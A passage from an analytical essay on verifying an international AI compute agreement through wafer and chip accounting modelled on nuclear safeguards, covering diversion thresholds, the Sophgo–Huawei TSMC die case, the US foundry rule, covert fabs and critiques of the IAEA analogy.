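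The harm from discovering missing chips late depends on the agreement's compute limit. With 10,000 H100s, a cheat could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, so inspectors would have to find the loss before the cluster started. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years, so inspectors who discovered the loss after six months could still prevent most of the training run. They would have no similar chance to intervene if they discovered missing plutonium after a state had built a bomb with it.

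### Small losses over several years

A patient cheat can stay below any monthly threshold. The next table treats each stolen die as one H100 and ignores packaging losses. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that an AI chip typically lasts 3 to 6 years.

| Loss each month | Time to collect 10,000 | Time to collect 100,000 | Most that could be working at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wafer (36 good dies) | 23 years | 231 years | 1,300–2,600 |
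| 10 wafers (360 good dies) | 2.3 years | 23 years | 13,000–26,000 |
| 1 percentage point of yield (5,760 good dies) | 7 weeks | 17 months | 207,000–415,000 |

With monthly balance periods, stealing ten wafers a month would never count as protracted diversion under the IAEA's definition, because no single month's loss would come near 278 wafers. The pattern would show up in the permanent list of missing wafer codes if someone added up several years of entries.

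The last column has no counterpart in nuclear accounting. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stolen 8 kg loses only about 2 g in a decade. A state could take a little every year for 30 years and still use nearly all of it. If a thief steals chips at a steady rate, the stolen chips eventually fail as fast as new ones are added, and the stockpile stops growing. At one wafer a month, it would never reach 10,000 working chips.

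Old chips also become harder to hide than newer chips that provide the same computing power. If performance per watt keeps rising 1.6-fold a year, chips made four years from now will do the work of 10,000 H100s on about 1.5 MW instead of 10 MW. A cheat running the H100s would still need 10 MW, along with cooling equipment that is recognisable in satellite images.

Missing chips would also matter less over time in a race between countries. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a stockpile equal to 1% of it today would equal less than 0.03% in three years. But this helps only if the agreement is meant to stop one country from overtaking another. If the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, the rest of the world's chips are irrelevant, and better algorithms make the missing chips more dangerous until they break. An agreement that capped chip production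 would also slow the growth that shrinks the stockpile's share.

Inspectors could eventually drop old losses from the running total, but the waiting period shouldn't start on the day a wafer disappears, because a die in a sealed box doesn't wear out the way a chip in a busy data centre does. Someone could store good dies for five years, package them all at once and then run them for several more, so the ledger would need to keep the codes of missing wafers and dies for at least a decade.

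## Where does the comparison with fissile material break down?

An agreement could revise its significant quantity as chips and algorithms improve. Some other differences between wafers and nuclear material are harder to fix, because they limit what inspectors could conclude even from a perfect count.

### Blank wafers and the start of the books

Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, but blank wafers are an ordinary commodity. SEMI (2023) forecast that fabs worldwide would be able to process 9.6 million 300 mm wafers a month in 2026. Shipments fit that figure reasonably well. Suppliers shipped 3,756 million square inches of silicon in the third quarter of 2026 (SEMI, 2026), enough for about 11.4 million 300 mm wafers a month at about 110 square inches each. The actual number of 300 mm wafers was lower because some fabs use smaller wafers.

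The example fab's 10,000 monthly starts are about 0.1% of the forecast capacity. At 36 good H100 dies per wafer, the processors for all 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count could fit on about 560,000 wafers, which the world's 300 mm fabs could process in less than two days. Memory chips also take up wafers. SEMI (2026) projects that memory fabs will have a capacity of 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026, though only part of that goes to AI chips.

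Inspectors therefore couldn't detect a diversion by balancing the world's supply of wafers. A 1% error in the 9.6 million would be 96,000 wafers, enough for about 3.5 million H100 dies.

Prices wouldn't give a warning either. SEMI (2026) reports that suppliers earned $11.4 billion in 2025 from 12,973 million square inches of silicon, or about $96 per 300 mm wafer. The 2,780 blanks needed for 100,000 H100s would cost about $270,000, less than the price of nine finished H100s.

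Uranium ore is fairly common too, and the IAEA applies lighter rules until the uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. States with an Additional Protocol tell the IAEA where their mines and mills are and admit inspectors at 24 hours' notice, but they don't have to keep detailed accounts of these sites, according to Baker. Krawec describes a voluntary IAEA scheme for reporting imports and exports of uranium ore concentrate. Wafer suppliers could similarly report their deliveries without anyone having to track every blank wafer.

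Purity would not be a useful starting point for silicon accounting, because a blank wafer is already extremely pure and the fab deliberately adds impurities to it. The important change is the first exposure through a photomask, which commits the wafer to a particular design. But this happens inside a machine, so inspectors would find it hard to observe.

| Where the books could open | Advantage | Weakness |
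|---|---|---|
| At the wafer supplier | Covers blanks sold to undeclared fabs | Millions of wafers a month, nearly all for other products |
| On delivery to a declared fab | The supplier has its own record of the number | Misses blanks sent elsewhere |
| At the first exposure | Each wafer already has a known design | Relies on the fab to record every exposure |
| At the end of the line | Few objects, all of them valuable | Misses scrap and wafers removed half-finished |

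Delivery to the fab looks like the best point to start accounting for wafers, because inspectors can compare the supplier's records with the fab's before any processing begins. The ledger could leave a wafer's product type unspecified until its first exposure. A wafer that never received a pattern would stay on the books as a blank or a monitor wafer.

The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It suggest starting later in the supply chain, at fabrication, and also monitoring key inputs such as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. This would put the controls where the supply chain is narrow, but it would leave out the supplier's independent count of blank wafers.

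Supplier reports would also need careful reading. Packagers buy 300 mm wafers too, for example to make the silicon base that connects an AI processor to its memory, so a large delivery to a company without a declared fab could be innocent.

### Declared chips, undeclared uses

A state can't make a bomb from reactor fuel while the fuel stays in the reactor. If inspectors find all the declared plutonium in its recorded location, they have good evidence that none of it is in a weapon.

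With chips, the same finding proves much less, because an owner can break an agreement by running a different program, without moving a chip. A declared cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, and every ledger from the blank wafer store to the data centre would still balance.

Missing chips are also weaker evidence of a serious violation than missing plutonium, because plutonium has very few harmless uses for a thief, whereas someone who steals AI chips might want to sell them to a bank or a film studio.

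Chip accounting can therefore only get chips to places where somebody monitors their use. Koopmanschap and Barten separate the problem of bringing new chips into monitored facilities from the problem of making sure those facilities obey the rules. For the second, they propose giving inspectors continuing access to the chips, installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring power use and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the last resort is to switch the chips off.

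Nuclear inspections offer little guidance on how to detect violations from limited access to source code, AI models and hardware. Baker points out that inspectors may have to do this for AI, which nuclear arms control has never required.

The range of possible uses also makes it harder to decide which wafers belong in the ledger. According to If Anyone Builds It, inspectors can currently recognise AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, though the notes say designs will change. An inspector at a fab could check only the circuits, because the packager adds the memory later.

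Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to AI accelerators and leave open whether consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors could also be used to violate an agreement. If they could, a developer might build a cluster from chips the ledger doesn't cover. Covering every advanced chip would close this gap, but inspectors would then have to track phone and laptop chips from wafer to buyer.

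### No radiation and no particles

Nuclear material emits radiation, so inspectors can often check a declaration with their own instruments. A portable detector can help them distinguish real fuel from a dummy, sometimes without opening the container. A wafer in a closed carrier gives no such signal, so inspectors have to open the carrier to check what is inside.

Enriching uranium also leaves evidence. Centrifuges scatter tiny particles that can travel some distance from the machines, and inspectors look for these by wiping surfaces in the enrichment plant. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

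Fabs release waste, including heat and fluorine compounds from etching, which might help show that an unmarked building contains a fab. But fabs that make different kinds of chips, including chips for cars, use many of the same chemicals, so the waste wouldn't reveal what was on the wafers.

The lack of physical signatures would matter most after a gap in monitoring. Physicists can estimate how much plutonium an old graphite reactor produced over its lifetime by measuring trace elements in the graphite. A lithography machine retains no comparable physical trace of how many AI wafers it has exposed. It keeps usage logs, but the operator could alter them.

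If inspectors managed to obtain a chip, they could examine its circuits under a microscope to learn who designed it, which process the fab used and often which company made it. An outside laboratory used this method to expose the largest known evasion of the controls on AI chip production.

### The dies that Sophgo ordered

In 2020 the United States barred chipmakers that use American technology from supplying Huawei without a licence. TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei that September. In October 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor die that TSMC had made.

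The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency hardware company Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and told the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the United States added the company to its trade blacklist in January 2025.

CSIS reported in March 2025 that, according to government sources, TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and Huawei had all of them. Patel and colleagues later put the number above 2.9 million. The two figures are compatible, since CSIS gave a minimum, but neither is an audited count. Later teardowns support the claim that Huawei had TSMC dies. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that TechInsights had also found TSMC dies in samples of the newer Ascend 910C.

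With about 80 die sites on each wafer, two million dies would take at least 25,000 wafers, or two and a half months of wafer starts at the example fab. Huawei could use the dies to make up to a million 910Cs, equivalent to about 770,000 H100s if every package worked.

The false information in this account was about who would use the dies, so TSMC could still have recorded every wafer start, scrapped wafer, reject and shipment correctly. MUF would have been zero, because nobody had taken any dies from the fab.

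To find the problem, inspectors would have had to treat the customer as another material balance area. Sophgo's ledger would then have listed two million large processor dies as received, and inspectors could have asked to see them or the products that contained them. Readable electronic codes on the dies from Huawei's chips could also have led inspectors to wafers that TSMC had recorded under Sophgo's name.

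Nuclear accountants match the shipper's records with the receiver's. But chips often change hands several times, and each sale gives a smuggler another opportunity. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

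According to one estimate in the same interview, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The more than ten smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed establish a minimum for the total. The total itself is much less certain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected.

Feldgoise and his colleagues compared five ways of checking where exported chips are and concluded that only physical inspections and a method based on signal timing are currently good enough. With the timing method, a trusted server measures how long the chip takes to reply, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following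 up suspicious results.

### The foundry rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security responded to the Sophgo case in January 2025 with its foundry due-diligence rule, which makes contract chipmakers (foundries) check more than the customer's name. The rule presumes that any logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or more advanced process is a controlled AI chip that needs an export licence.

A foundry can overcome this presumption in two main ways. One is for the chip's designer to be a company that the US government has approved or temporarily authorised. The other is for the foundry or an approved packager outside China to package the chip and confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule raises this limit in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

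The foundry can estimate the number of transistors from the size of the die:

transistors ≈ transistor density × die area

A 7 nm process fits roughly 90 million transistors into each square millimetre. At that density, one of the 910C's 665 mm² processor dies would have about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. Sophgo's order would therefore have needed a licence, whatever the company claimed about its customers.

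This check is close to what a wafer ledger needs, because it classifies a product by something inspectors can measure. Its weak point is the exemption for designers. As first issued, the rule authorised most designers based in Taiwan and a list of friendly countries until April 2026. After that, they had to apply for approval. A front company in one of those countries might have passed where Sophgo would have failed, although the rule also requires foundries to vet such designers and report sales to them.

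The rule was still in force in May 2025, when the US government announced that it would withdraw a broader rule on AI chip exports. But the rule is a national export control, so the US government can change it without consulting other countries. It also gives no information about a Chinese foundry's sales to Chinese chip designers, which an agreement between the US and China would have to cover.

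### Plants outside the books

Even if every customer were genuine, a ledger would cover only the fabs a state declared. Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq how serious this limitation was.

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered an extensive secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings next to the ones they had been inspecting. Baker describes the programme as nearly successful.

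He attributes the failure partly to the assumptions of the people who negotiated the safeguards system around 1970. They expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants. They also had no good technical method for finding such plants, and governments wouldn't have accepted inspectors with wide powers to search.

Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". The IAEA first began using powers it already had but had neglected, including environmental sampling. The Additional Protocol of 1997 then gave it wider powers.

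The reform spread slowly because each state had to ratify its own protocol. Baker knows of no major failure where comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol were both in force. That record is encouraging, but it can include only violations that someone discovered.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no one can currently make frontier AI chips in a covert fab, because the fabs needed are too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to remain true in the coming years. It would become less certain if an agreement had to stop smaller amounts of computing power, since a cheat could then use a smaller fab or less advanced chips.

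Even a hidden line that finished 1,000 wafers a month, about a tenth of the example fab's output, could supply a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents every month if packaging losses were low. By the estimates used earlier, a cluster of that size takes 810 wafers of Ascend dies. The line would still need at least one of nearly every kind of tool, along with clean rooms, pure water, chemicals and hundreds of skilled staff.

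China's efforts to make its own tools weaken one of the safeguards against this. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, so its sales records can show where they all are. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret Chinese project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

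If Chinese companies can make and maintain a full set of tools, inspectors will lose the independent records of foreign suppliers and will need access to the Chinese toolmakers as well as the fabs. Some agreements would require that access before China has its own EUV machine, because SMIC already makes Ascend dies with older lithography machines.

Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement still seems right for a complete advanced fab on a secret site, but it is less reassuring about a second line inside a declared fab or next to one. The declared plant would provide an innocent explanation for the electricity, chemicals, deliveries and staff, much as Iraq's declared facilities gave people a legitimate reason to work at the site. Inspectors should therefore have access to neighbouring buildings from the beginning, rather than negotiate for it after a failure.

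The draft treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It also raise the concern that a state could join an agreement, build up its chip industry with permission and then withdraw. The notes therefore recommend tighter restrictions on chipmaking equipment than on chips, which usually last only a few years.

### Is nuclear control the wrong model?

Some critics think these differences are too great for nuclear safeguards to be a useful model. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue this in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which describes the nuclear non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel. The system allows some countries to use nuclear materials for energy and keeps others from using them for weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no such input.

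They accept that a few companies dominate advanced chip production, but expect this to be temporary. Export controls give other countries a strong incentive to develop substitutes, and smugglers already get around the controls. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed. If freely available models become good enough for most military and criminal purposes, a state may have little reason to build a large secret stock of chips.

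Horowitz and Kahn also argue that the two technologies differ in strategic value. Even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once, whereas the value of AI increases gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence might create a similar sudden advantage, but consider this unproven. They would rather build on international standards and existing regulators, following examples such as civil aviation and telecommunications.

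Another objection, made by Stewart (2023) in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, is that nobody has yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Governments strengthened nuclear safeguards because they agreed that the danger was urgent. Without similar agreement about AI, he expects them to be unwilling to act together, and an excellent wafer ledger wouldn't change that.

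Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises two further objections, that AI is intangible and that private companies dominate it. The first applies to AI models, which people can copy, but not to wafers. Private ownership doesn't rule out inspection, since the IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants.

Baker reaches nearly the opposite conclusion on scarcity. He points out that the supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated, while uranium sources, processing equipment and nuclear facilities are spread more widely. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to If Anyone Builds It. Wafers are common, but probably only two or three plants can run the process used for most AI chips. High-bandwidth memory has three main producers.

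Baker and Horowitz and Kahn disagree mainly about how long chip production will stay concentrated. Baker's argument is strong for an agreement that starts while it still is, and Horowitz and Kahn's becomes stronger as China builds more fabs and tools. But an agreement that included China would not have to depend on other countries controlling the technology, because inspectors could count wafers in Chinese fabs as long as the Chinese government let them in. The end of the foreign monopoly would make it easier to leave the agreement and harder to find hidden fabs, but it wouldn't make the records from declared fabs less accurate.

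The argument about algorithms is harder to answer. If a few hundred chips were enough to build a dangerous system, inspectors would have to detect losses of a dozen wafers or fewer, and the many chips already sold would be a bigger problem than new ones. Developers don't seem to expect this soon, since they are still adding chips rapidly. But they may be buying chips to go beyond today's capabilities, while a cheater might only want to reproduce those capabilities with fewer chips.

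Krawec assesses the IAEA's verification tools one by one, without arguing for or against an "IAEA for AI". She notes that critics often reject that idea by judging the institution as a whole. Some of the tools, such as the analysis of public sources, don't depend on radioactivity. She also recommends copying the IAEA's practice of comparing states' declarations with inspectors' findings and information from other sources.

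Some nuclear accounting tools transfer to fabs much better than others. Lists of numbered items, matched shipping records and surprise inspections transfer well because they don't rely on any special property of uranium. A fab inspectorate would need replacements for radiation detectors and particle sampling, which do rely on such properties.

Public sources could provide part of the replacement. The IAEA's system automatically collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and updates twice a day. Analysts check the entries for the countries they follow. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or company, and suggests including patents and shipping information. A database for fabs could also track building permits, job advertisements and orders for tools. A state that wanted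 to hide a fab would have to keep these records out of public view for years, while construction workers, engineers and suppliers came and went.
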